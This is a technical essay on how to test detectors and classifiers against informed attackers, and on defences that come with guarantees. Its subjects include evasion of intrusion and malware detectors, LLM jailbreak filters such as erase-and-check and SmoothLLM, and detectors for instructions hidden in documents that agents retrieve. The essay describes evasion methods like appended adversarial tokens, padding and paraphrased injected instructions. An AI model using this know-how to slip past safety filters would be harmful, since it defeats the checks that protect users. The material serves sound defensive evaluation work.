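The threat model should be specific enough that a test could disprove the defender's claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that stays 90% accurate when an attacker with full access may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a payload detector, a defender might claim to catch 95% of working versions of an exploit when the attacker knows the method but not the key, adds at most 1,000 bytes and sends at most 500 queries.

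Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the detector's design and training method and send it queries. They see no point in limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds to calculate instead of one. Limiting queries makes more sense, because every query reaches the detector and may raise an alarm.

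In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that attackers rarely have full access to an intrusion detector. They tested one attacker who knew which features the detector used and another who had to guess them. Neither needed to see the detector's verdicts. Their attack still evaded Kitsune, an advanced detector, more than 97% of the time in half the cases they tried.

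A defender can test a fix against several kinds of attacker, starting with the best informed. If an attacker with full access fails, those with less access should fail too. If that attacker succeeds, the results for attackers with less access show how much the fix depends on secrecy.

### Designing the new attack

The tester should start only when the fix is final. If the defender then changes it, the tester has to design another attack, because the earlier results apply to a different detector. The tester should be someone other than the defender if possible, since defenders have little incentive to look hard for flaws in their own work.

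A good starting point is to treat the original detector and the fix as a single system and look for inputs that pass both. This can take several attempts, and a tester who stops too early can overestimate the defence. One defence that Carlini and Wagner studied ran each image through a network 30 times with random parts switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the altered images in their first attack on the combined system. They traced the problem to their own search method, which could not make steady progress on the combined score. They then searched for images that many randomised copies of the network would all misclassify in the same way, and fooled the defence 98% of the time.

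Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a search has stalled in this way. For example, allowing larger changes may not raise the success rate, or random changes may succeed where the search fails. Attacks built without access to the detector may also work better than attacks built with it, which suggests the tester is using the extra knowledge poorly.

A tester who tries several attacks should count an input as evading the detector if any of them succeeds. Suppose attacks A and B each get 40 of 100 payloads through, and 15 payloads are in both groups of 40. At least one attack succeeds on 65 payloads, so the detection rate is 35%, compared with 60% against either attack alone.

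### Checking that the attack still works

A tester can easily produce an input that passes the detector but no longer works as an attack. This is a particular risk with network traffic, because many detectors use statistics calculated from a series of packets. The tester can edit those statistics freely, but no real series of packets may be able to produce the edited values.

Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, compared editing a statistic with changing the traffic itself. They tested a detector of encrypted traffic between malware and the server that controls it. The detector used 86 statistics for each connection and missed 2.7% of unmodified malicious connections. It missed 35.5% when they raised only the duration statistic, and 26.1% when they lengthened the connections by delaying the last packets in the recorded traffic.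 The second figure is probably lower because the delay also changed other statistics.

The same check applies to text. A person must still be able to read the altered advertisement, and a language model must still carry out the altered request.

### Measuring detection and false alarms

The detection rate depends on how far the tester changed the input, so one figure is not enough. Novo and Morla also multiplied the duration of the malicious connections by various amounts:

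| Duration of malicious connections | Share missed by the detector |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.7% |
| 2 times as long | 4.9% |
| 5 times as long | 57.9% |
| 10 times as long | 66.7% |
| 20 times as long | 78.6% |
| 100 times as long | 91.9% |

A tester who only doubled the durations would have thought the detector robust. The larger increases may hinder the attacker, since malware that keeps each connection open much longer may contact its server less often. If the attacker learns by sending queries, the tester can instead plot detection against the number of queries, using figures like those Lowd and Meek collected for spam filters.

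For the last step, the defender needs harmless data that was not used to train the detector or set its threshold. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or, better, a curve covering many thresholds. Two of the detectors they studied had to flag 40% of unaltered small colour photographs to catch 70% of the adversarial examples made from such photographs. The detectors' designers had made no claims about this set of images. On a busy network, even a 1% false-positive rate usually produces too many false alarms.

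Testing on equal numbers of harmless and malicious inputs can hide this problem. In Novo and Morla's balanced test, 92.7% of the detector's alarms were correct, but it flagged 7.3% of normal connections. If one connection in a thousand were malicious, a million connections would produce 973 correct alarms and about 73,000 false ones, so only 1.3% of alarms would be correct.

### How researchers learned to test this way

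Much of this advice comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers repeatedly broke defences that had done well in their designers' own tests. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. Two others trained a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. They caught about 98% of those made from handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about the defence, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more.

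By the following year, more designers claimed that their defences could withstand an informed attacker. Athalye and colleagues tested nine such defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference, excluding those that came with a proof. They broke six completely and one partly. All seven interfered with the gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to an input will most affect the output. This blocked standard attacks but did not remove the inputs that fooled the classifier.

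One of the seven defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers considered an attack on a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging over the choices. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero. Another defence combined a new pixel encoding with training on adversarial examples. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack, but a better attack reduced this to 30%. The same kind of training alone gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack. The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken both relied on training with adversarial examples.

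In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, and broke all of them. They found that the designers' tests were typically incomplete, and that no single method of attack would have worked against every defence. A standard set of automated attacks can therefore find obvious failures, but it can't replace a tester who studies the particular fix. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported similar failures among defences for language models when attackers adapted to them.

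The success rates don't carry over directly to text and payloads. Someone attacking an image classifier can usually change any pixel but has to keep the changes small, whereas someone attacking a payload detector has to preserve the exploit but may be free to add a lot of padding. Both kinds of classifier still need to be tested against an attacker who knows the defence.

### A timing detector that faced only an uninformed attacker

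Some current work still omits this test. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, set out to protect detectors built on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal input, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is abnormal. A known attack called PANDA evades such detectors by changing only the times between packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti therefore measured how much of the reconstruction error came from the timing data:

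S = error in the timing data / total error

Their detector raises an alarm when S is at least 0.16. It missed 111 of 39,058 altered groups of packets and wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 unmodified groups. But for two types of attack on a smart light bulb, it caught only 28% and 24% of the altered traffic.

Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not know about the new detector, and left informed attackers to future work. They acknowledged that an attacker could change other parts of the packets while keeping the timing close to normal. An informed attacker could also try to spread the error more evenly while keeping the total low enough to pass the original detector. Their only test attack was a version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in a direction computed from the gradient. Carlini and Wagner warned in 2017 against relying on this method alone, because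 most detectors that catch it fail against stronger attacks.

Another problem was that the detector examined altered traffic that existed only in the computer's memory and had never become packets. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved it as packets, they had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep them in order. The reconstruction error then returned almost to that of the original attack, so the original detector would probably have caught the altered traffic anyway. Their other detector, a small autoencoder trained only on timing, did examine saved packets. It missed 19 of 1,342 altered groups, but many of those may no longer have evaded the original detector.

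### NetGuise and three possible defences

Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) went further in *NetGuise* by letting both sides adapt. They studied censors who block encrypted traffic based on the size, direction and timing of a connection's first 30 packets. The attacker tries to get past the censor by making blocked traffic look like a particular permitted application. Their attack, also called NetGuise, can pad and delay packets but can't remove, add or reorder them. By default, it can add up to 30% more data and 50% more time.

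Researchers first tested repeated retraining against an attack called NetGuise. In each round, they added the latest altered traffic to the classifier's training data and then retrained the attack. NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after one round and 43.5% after four, with a smaller drop each time. Over the same rounds, the success rate of an older attack called BAP fell from 18.4% to 4.5%. A defender who tested only against BAP would have thought retraining had almost solved the problem.

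Wu and colleagues also tried changing what input the classifier received. In the table, F1 summarises how well the classifier identifies unmodified traffic, and 100% is perfect.

| Information used by the classifier | Successful evasion | F1 on unmodified traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| First 50 packets | 43.6% | 98.8% |
| First 100 packets | 26.1% | 97.7% |
| First 30 packets, without their sizes | 42.3% | 62.1% |
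| First 30 packets, direction only | 2.74% | 41.5% |

Reading 100 packets greatly reduced evasion without harming accuracy, but NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets. An attacker who knew about the longer window would try to alter the rest too, so the 26.1% is closer to a replay result than to a test with an informed attacker. Reading more packets also means the censor has to wait longer before deciding and store more information about each connection.

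Removing features that the attacker can change gives a more dependable result. Padding and delaying packets doesn't affect their direction, so it can't change the decision of a classifier that uses only direction. The remaining 2.74% must come from mistakes that the classifier would make anyway. This holds for any attack that only pads and delays packets, but an attacker who could add packets might change the pattern of directions. The major drawback is that the classifier can no longer identify ordinary traffic reliably. Han and colleagues proposed removing only the features that are easiest to manipulate, which reduced evasion by more than 50% in most of their tests.

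All these NetGuise figures assume that the attacker can see the first 30 packets before altering any, which Wu and colleagues treat as an upper limit. When the attacker had to alter each packet without seeing later ones, the average success rate on the same data was 33.2%. They also sent 200 altered connections through a test network, where the success rate was 80.1%, so the attack did not depend on changes that would disappear in real packets.

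### Training on one attack to stop others

Retraining is useful only if it protects against more than the attacks in the training data. Novo and Morla tested whether it does by adding altered malicious connections to the training data and then trying other kinds of alteration. The table gives the share of malicious connections that each detector missed. "Core statistics" covers most of the basic counts and times for a connection. The attacks in the first three columns can only increase values, which is the same limit a real attacker would face. The attack in the last column can also reduce them.

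| Attack added to the training data | Duration | Duration, packets and bytes | Core statistics | All 86 statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 58.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| Duration | 1.6% | 11.6% | 70.1% | 95.2% |
| Duration, packets and bytes | 3.3% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Core statistics | 28.5% | 16.1% | 0.1% | 87.2% |
| All 86 statistics | 36.1% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 0.1% |

Each detector stopped nearly all attacks of the kind it had trained on, but protection against other kinds varied widely. Training on changes to duration, packets and bytes also worked against changes to duration alone, but training on changes to all 86 statistics, including duration, did not. Novo and Morla suggest that duration may have less influence on training when many other statistics change too.

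Performance on unmodified traffic fell modestly. Accuracy dropped from 95% to 91% at worst, and the share of malicious connections missed rose from 2.7% to 6% at most.

Even the very low figures come from replayed attacks, which Novo and Morla had calculated against the original detector. When they calculated a new attack on all 86 statistics against a retrained detector, it missed 90.2% of the altered connections, compared with 0.1% of the altered connections in its training data.

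Novo and Morla then repeated the process for five rounds. When the training data included the original traffic and altered connections from every earlier round, the fifth detector missed at most 0.1% of the connections from any of those rounds. When it included only the original traffic and the latest round, the fifth detector missed 55.3% of the connections from the second round. Defenders should therefore keep every old attack and replay all of them after each fix. Wu and colleagues trained on only the latest round, so a censor who kept earlier examples might have reduced NetGuise's success further.

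The results from later rounds call for some caution because Novo and Morla's attack again used a single step of the fast gradient sign method. Of the detectors trained on only the latest round, the third missed 8.9% of the connections altered to evade it, but 85.4% of those altered to evade the original detector. Athalye and colleagues describe this pattern, in which an attack works worse on the detector it targets than one made for a different detector, as one of the signs of a stalled search. A stronger attack might have found more weaknesses, including in the detectors trained on all the earlier examples as well.

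### Signs of a weak test

The easiest sign to check for is an attack designed after the fix was complete. A large collection of older attacks is not a substitute. The tests of KIDS with random keys lacked an attack designed after the fix.

Some testers assume that the attacker can't learn a setting, but don't check how much the result depends on keeping it secret. The defender can repeat the test with the setting revealed and report both results. A tester can also train a copy of the detector on similar data, attack the copy, and try the successful attacks on the original. Carlini and Wagner did this with the defence that switched off random parts of a network, and 90% of the altered digits that fooled their copy also fooled the original.

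A score that works at one threshold may still differ only slightly between unmodified and altered traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti's score averaged about 0.037 for unmodified camera traffic and 0.32 for altered traffic, so a threshold of 0.16 separated them easily. For ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on a local network, the averages were about 0.12 and 0.19, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag a typical unmodified group of packets and a threshold of 0.2 would miss a typical altered one.

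Altered inputs that no longer work can distort the result in either direction. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, only about 53% of the traffic that BAP produced was valid, and they counted the rest as failed evasions. That is reasonable for measuring an attack, but it can make a detector look better than it is. If 50 of 100 altered payloads no longer work and 20 of the other 50 get through, the detector has caught 60% of the working attacks, but counting the broken payloads as failed evasions would raise that figure to 80%.

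## Building a detector around a stated guarantee

An informed tester can show that a detector fails, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. To rule out a whole class of attacks, a defender has to define the changes an attacker can make, then choose a detector whose worst result over those changes is acceptable.

This is a min-max problem:

minimise over w: Σ max L(f(x′, w), yᵢ), with each maximum over all x′ in A(xᵢ)

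The sum runs over the training examples, where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label, +1 for malicious and −1 for harmless. A(xᵢ) is the set of all inputs that an attacker could make from xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. The detector's settings, such as its word weights, are w, and f(x′, w) is the score they give to x′. The loss L grows as the score moves to the wrong side of the threshold. The inner maximum finds the version of each example with the highest loss, and the outer minimum finds the settings that keep the sum of these losses lowest.

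In ordinary training, A(xᵢ) contains only xᵢ. With a larger set, the attacker chooses x′ after the defender has fixed w. The method therefore assumes the attacker knows the detector completely, and its result doesn't depend on a key.

To guarantee anything about new inputs, the defender needs a way to find the inner maximum, or at least an upper limit on it, for any input that arrives. A low total in training does not provide this. Finding the maximum or a limit is usually the hard part. If an attacker could replace each word in a 20-word text with any of 10,000 others, there would be about 10⁸⁰ versions, so useful designs avoid searching through them.

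### Training for missing words

Spammers who write "vi@gra" remove a word the filter relies on. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, modelled this as deletion, where the attacker can zero out up to K features of a message. They wanted a classifier that would still work after losing its K most useful features.

Suppose two filters add up word weights, start from a bias of −3, and block a message if the total is above zero. In the first filter, the five incriminating words in a message contribute 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. In the second, each contributes 1.5. Both filters give the message a score of 4.5, so they look equally good in an ordinary test. If the spammer disguises the two words that contribute most, the first filter's score falls to −0.5 and the message passes. The second filter's score falls to 1.5, so it still blocks the message.

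Globerson and Roweis built this difference into training. They used the hinge loss, which is zero if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1 and grows steadily otherwise. With up to K deletions, the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions towards the correct answer. For K = 2, s is 5 for the first filter and 3 for the second. The first has a worst-case loss of 1.5 and the second has none, although the ordinary loss is zero for both.

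Training also penalises large weights, as Lowd and Meek did when they retrained their maximum entropy filter. That penalty applies to all large weights alike, but the worst-case loss depends on which words occur together in a message. A large weight does little harm if the message contains plenty of other evidence.

The worst deletion depends on the weights, so the search for weights seems to need another search inside it for every message. Globerson and Roweis avoided this by rewriting s as a minimum:

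s = min (K × z + Σ vⱼ), with vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the contribution of word j, z is a cut-off, and vⱼ is the amount by which cⱼ exceeds z. In the first filter, a cut-off of 2 gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and no other cut-off gives less. Both searches are now minimisations, so standard software can solve them together as a quadratic program.

The program needs a variable for almost every combination of message and word, so 1,000 messages and 1,000 words require about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary support vector machine. Globerson and Roweis considered a program of this size feasible in 2006. Lowd and Meek's 500,000 messages would have made it far too large, but a defender could instead train step by step and recompute the worst deletions as the weights change.

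A weaker attacker can make the problem harder to solve. Globerson and Roweis also considered an attacker who must delete the same K words from every message. They found no efficient solution, only the option of listing every possible choice, and there are about 43 billion ways to choose 10 words from 57.

Globerson and Roweis tested the first method on two collections of email, training on only 50 messages at a time. On a public collection, it made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine even when they deleted nothing. On one researcher's own mail, it did better with up to 20 deletions, and beyond that neither classifier was useful. The deletions were random, so they were easier to withstand than ones a spammer would choose. They also chose K using messages with the same number of deletions as the test messages, but a real defender would have to guess that number.

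You can easily check the guarantee for a particular message by subtracting the K largest contributions and seeing whether the score is still above the threshold. The set A doesn't include additions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who disguises one word and adds thirty good ones.

### Scores that padding cannot lower

A filter without negative weights has no good words, so adding words can't lower its score. This is the simplest example of a monotonic classifier. In general, a classifier f is monotonic if

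x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature has a lower value in x′ than in x. If an attacker can only raise feature values, the worst version of a malicious input is the original, and the defender doesn't have to search for anything. If the second filter above also has no negative weights, it still blocks the message after any number of added words and any two disguised ones.

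The same change would make KIDS resist padding. Padding works because the detector divides by the number of words. If it added up the words' rarities instead, three unseen words would score at least 6 however much familiar text surrounded them, because each unseen word contributes 2 and no word contributes less than zero.

The sum should leave out transitions. Two familiar words in an unfamiliar order form an unseen transition with a rarity of 2. If the attacker puts a common word between them, the detector may find two familiar transitions instead, and the sum falls. Any feature that depends on adjacent content has this weakness.

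Long harmless payloads also score higher under a sum. If 1 word in 100 in harmless traffic is unseen, a 15-word request averages 0.15 unseen words, which add 0.3 to its score. A 600-word request averages six, which add 12. A threshold of 5 would catch the three-word attack but block most of these long requests. Raising the threshold for longer payloads would make the padding attack work again, because the attacker could add words to raise it. Setting a threshold for each page or form is safer, since the attacker can't choose which form has the vulnerability.

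Splitting the attack across payloads also still works. If the attacker sends the three unseen words in separate payloads, each payload scores little more than 2. The guarantee doesn't cover this because splitting removes part of the attack from each payload instead of adding to it. The defender has to join the payloads before adding up the score. The guarantee also doesn't cover bytes added inside a word. Spaces between the letters add bytes but remove the word, and KIDS ignores the single letters that remain.

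A defender must therefore choose features that the attacker can change in only one direction. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) did this for a malware detector in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector and could make any number of changes that were easy and did not risk breaking the malware.

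They went through the features of an existing detector one category at a time:

- They kept the library functions that a program imports. An attacker can import extra functions and never use them, but removing one that the malware needs is much harder.
- They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because attackers can easily change these to anything they like.
- They dropped short sequences of calls to Windows functions, which an attacker can break up by inserting calls that do nothing.
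- They turned counts into yes-or-no features, such as whether a program opened at least 32 files. An attacker can open more files but can't easily open fewer.
- They reversed the features for digital signatures, so that a missing signature from a trusted company raised the score. Anyone can remove a signature, but getting a trusted company to sign malware is difficult.

About half of the 200,000 original features remained. Incer and colleagues then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees, constrained so that increasing a feature's value could never lower the score. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes a similar design for the log of a program's actions, in which new lines can never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. This prevents malware from lowering its score through a long record of ordinary activity, but it also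 means that a harmless program's score can't fall, even if the program runs for weeks.

### Checking shortened copies of a text

Large language models and other neural text classifiers don't have a simple list of weights, and making one monotonic would be difficult. A defender can build a guarantee around such a classifier without changing it. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a procedure that works with any filter that labels a text harmful or safe.

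Against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, the procedure is:

1. Run the filter on the whole text.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Continue until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the text if the filter labels any version harmful.

To prove the guarantee, suppose an attacker appends m tokens, where m is at most d, to a harmful request P that the filter recognises. The shortened version with the last m tokens removed is P. The filter labels P harmful, so the procedure blocks the text, whatever the added tokens are and however the attacker found them.

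The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of altered requests as the filter catches of unaltered ones, and the defender can measure the filter's share without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to judge requests, recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, recognised all 120 it was tested on, but with so few requests its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%.

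The procedure correctly classified more than 97% of harmless requests with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT, for up to 30 removed tokens. False alarms stayed rare, even though every extra check could raise one, because the filter tends to make the same mistakes on similar texts. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT to recognise shortened harmless requests as safe.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. Protecting against up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. If the tokens can go anywhere, the procedure has to try removing every possible set of up to 20 tokens. The table shows the number of checks for a received text of 23 tokens, up to 3 of which the attacker may have added.

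| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 67 |
| Scattered anywhere | 2,048 |

For a text of 100 tokens, the last figure rises to 166,751. With DistilBERT on a fast graphics processor, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.32 seconds per request to protect against two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Protection against a single block of up to 30 tokens took only 0.30 seconds. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, and included this case to show the method could handle it. A defender could reasonably use only the block version, but would have no guarantee against scattered tokens if such an attack appeared.

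### Voting over random copies

Several newer proposals check randomly altered copies of a text and use the majority result. This limits the number of checks, but the guarantee is probabilistic and in some cases also depends on an assumption about the attack.

SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, changes random characters in N copies of a prompt and runs the model on each. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the proof. If α is the probability that the attack fails on one random copy, the defence works when the attack fails on at least half of the copies, which happens with probability

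Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time.

To calculate α, the proof assumes that an attack fails if and only if at least k characters of the added text change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice. In its tests, attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, so it assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes.

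Suppose 80% of the random copies have at least k changes. Under the original assumption, α is 0.8. If a quarter of attacks survive that many changes, α may be as low as 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, in which case the probability that the defence works falls to 83%. If α is well below a half, voting makes the attack more likely to succeed.

Even the weaker assumption describes only known attacks. Gibberish strings often stop working when a few characters change, but a persuasive request in plain English may still work with several spelling mistakes. Like a perplexity filter, the guarantee relies on a side effect of how attackers searched for their prompts.

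*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its guarantee on the number of tokens the attacker changes. The method separates fixed instructions from the part the attacker can alter, and removes random tokens from that part.

A simplified example shows how this can produce a certificate. Suppose each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens, and the attacker has replaced three. The probability that a copy contains none of the replacements is

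(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73

Copies without any replaced tokens look the same as copies of the original text, so the attack can affect at most 27% of the votes. If 90% of the copies of the original text lead to the right decision, at least 63% of the copies of the altered text do too, and the majority doesn't change. With ten replaced tokens, only 33% of the copies are free of them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

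The model now has to judge a text from a tenth of its words, which is hard, so Cheng and colleagues trained it to cope with the missing words. They report that gradient-guided attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time instead of 84.2%, and that the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, so the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

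### Reading what the recipient reads

An attacker can sometimes evade a detector that reads an input differently from the recipient. A web server treats "%65" in an address as the letter "e", so a detector that looks for "select" will miss "s%65lect" unless it decodes the address first.

The defender can normalise each input by converting equivalent forms into one standard form before scoring. If N is the conversion and N(x′) = N(x), then the detector gives x and x′ the same score. This holds for any classifier and needs no training. The attacker can no longer change the score by swapping one of these forms for another, though the classifier itself is no better.

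The approach also works on features. Windows programs can load a library function at startup or while running, and an attacker can easily switch between them. Incer and colleagues merged the two into a single feature, so switching had no effect on their detector.

The conversion has to match what the recipient does. An application that decodes "%2565" once gets "%65", while one that decodes it twice gets "e". A detector that assumes the wrong number of decoding steps will score a text that the application never processes. Passing the application the normalised text instead of the original makes this mismatch less likely but can damage legitimate content. For example, replacing Cyrillic letters with similar Latin ones reveals some disguised English words but makes Russian mail unreadable.

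Normalising also discards evidence of evasion. A spam filter that joins separated letters can read the hidden word, but it should record that they were separated, since few legitimate senders write that way.

For structured inputs, the defender can model the syntax. If a website puts a visitor's entry into a database query as a name, the detector can parse the finished query and check that the entry is still a single piece of text. An entry that adds a condition or a command changes the structure of the query, and padding it with harmless text doesn't undo the change. The guarantee covers every attack that alters the structure, if the detector and the database parse the query in the same way. It doesn't cover a visitor who enters someone else's name, because the structure stays the same.

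Free text has no such grammar of permitted meanings, and the same sentence can be harmless or malicious depending on where it appears. "Send the payment to this account" belongs in an invoice that a user has asked a program to pay, but not in a hotel review. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector built for this problem. The detector protects agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and web search on a user's behalf, from instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

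Their detector uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For each sentence sⱼ in a document s that an agent retrieves for a request q, it calculates

embedding(q and s) − embedding(q and s without sⱼ)

The difference shows how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole. A small classifier takes this difference and the sentence's own embedding as input, and the detector removes any sentence that the classifier labels malicious.

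The context made a large difference on AgentDyn, a test with long and varied tasks. With the full detector, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks without an attack. This fell to 28.3% when the detector did not use the user's request and to 16.7% when it did not use the rest of the document. A detector that can't distinguish instructions that belong in a document from those that don't tends to delete useful sentences.

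### Searching for bad cases instead of ruling them out

Modelling meaning makes a detector harder to fool but doesn't prove that it can't be fooled. Nobody knows how to list every way of phrasing an instruction, so Liu and colleagues turned to adversarial training. It uses the same min-max formula but replaces the inner maximum with the loss on the altered examples a search finds. The true maximum may be higher, so a low loss in adversarial training is only evidence of resistance.

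They mixed two losses:

(1 − α) × loss on the original examples + α × loss on the altered examples

The setting α controls how much weight the altered examples get. Liu and colleagues produced these examples in two ways. First, they shifted each malicious sentence's embedding slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, although the result might not match any real sentence. Second, they had a language model rewrite each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles. These rewrites were real text, but they were not designed to evade the detector. Liu and colleagues call this second method "somewhat heuristic" because it has no principled objective.

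They then tested the detectors with attacks that neither method had used in training. Another language model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, with feedback after each round on whether the attack had worked. The table gives the results for the paraphrase method. "Tasks" is the share of tasks that the agent completed when not under attack, and "attacks" is the share of these adaptive attacks that succeeded. AgentDojo is an older test with shorter tasks.

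| Detector | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| α = 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| α = 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| α = 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Most of the protection came from the context-aware detector itself. On AgentDojo, adversarial training then reduced the remaining attacks to zero, which is impressive for such a simple way of generating examples. However, the agent completed 42% of its tasks instead of 58%, though Liu and colleagues call this loss modest. On AgentDyn, the mildest setting in the table reduced task completion by ten percentage points and stopped hardly any more attacks. At the strongest setting, the agent completed no tasks.

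The two training methods gave similar results, though paraphrasing usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that older techniques based on small numerical changes, including certified ones, might also help with text. They may be right, but a certificate for an embedding would cover a set of vectors, and the embedding of an attacker's paraphrase could easily lie outside it.

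The zero on AgentDojo also applies only to this attacker, who had six rounds. An attacker with 600 might do better, and the method doesn't limit how much better. Erase-and-check's 92% with Llama 2 looks weaker, but further attempts can't reduce it as long as the attacker only adds tokens, and adds at most d of them.

### What the guarantees cost

Defenders often object that a guarantee makes a detector too slow, reduces its accuracy too much or covers the wrong changes. All three objections can be true, and the measured slowdowns and accuracy losses are sometimes large.

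Speed is the easiest to improve if the defender gives up the proof. Kumar and colleagues tried checking a random 30% of the shortened texts instead of all of them. This caught more than 90% of requests with up to 20 added tokens and took less than 0.03 seconds. Another version repeatedly removed the token whose removal most raised the filter's harmfulness score. With nine removals, it caught more than 94% in less than 0.06 seconds and blocked fewer than 4% of harmless requests. Without either method, 12 added tokens reduced the filter's detection rate to zero.

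These results are useful, but the attack targeted only the filter. An attacker who knew about the random checks could look for added text that makes as many shortened versions as possible look safe. The faster versions no longer have the proof, so they need the same adaptive tests as any other fix.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, argue that some tension between accuracy and resilience may be unavoidable when a model learns from limited data. Incer and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in their detector by training it on older scans and testing it on newer ones at five dates. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with a rate of 0.9%. Because the monotonic detector also used fewer features, the comparison doesn't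 show how much of the loss came from the missing features and how much from the constraint.

They responded by using both detectors and raising an alarm if either one did. To keep false alarms at about 1%, they raised each detector's alarm threshold. In one combination, the monotonic detector caught 56% of malware, the ordinary one caught 69%, and together they caught 73%. An attacker limited to the permitted changes can't hide any of the 56%, but may be able to hide the other 17%. Against attackers who don't try to evade it, the combination was almost as good as the ordinary detector on its own.

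Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in late 2018, when it added monotonic models to its antivirus service. It later reported that they caught less malware overall than ordinary models, as expected. But on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft combines its models by training another model on their outputs. Unlike a rule that lets either detector raise an alarm, this method preserves the guarantee only if a low score from an ordinary model can't outweigh a high one from a monotonic model.

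The guarantee also doesn't protect against malware that is simply new. When Incer and colleagues tested a monotonic detector about 14 months after its training data ended, its detection rate had fallen from 57% to 44%, and its false alarm rate had risen from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell further, from 68% to 47%, and both detectors needed retraining.

A guarantee that covers the wrong changes can be worse than no guarantee, because it encourages the defender to stop looking for weaknesses. It may cover too little if it assumes attackers can't do something that they can. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not get a trusted company's signature, and they checked their list of trusted companies by hand. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated real businesses to obtain valid certificates. A certificate stolen from a listed company would have helped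 these attackers against Incer and colleagues' detector, although one obtained by impersonating an unlisted business would not. Microsoft's monotonic models avoid the assumption by ignoring signatures, at some loss of accuracy.

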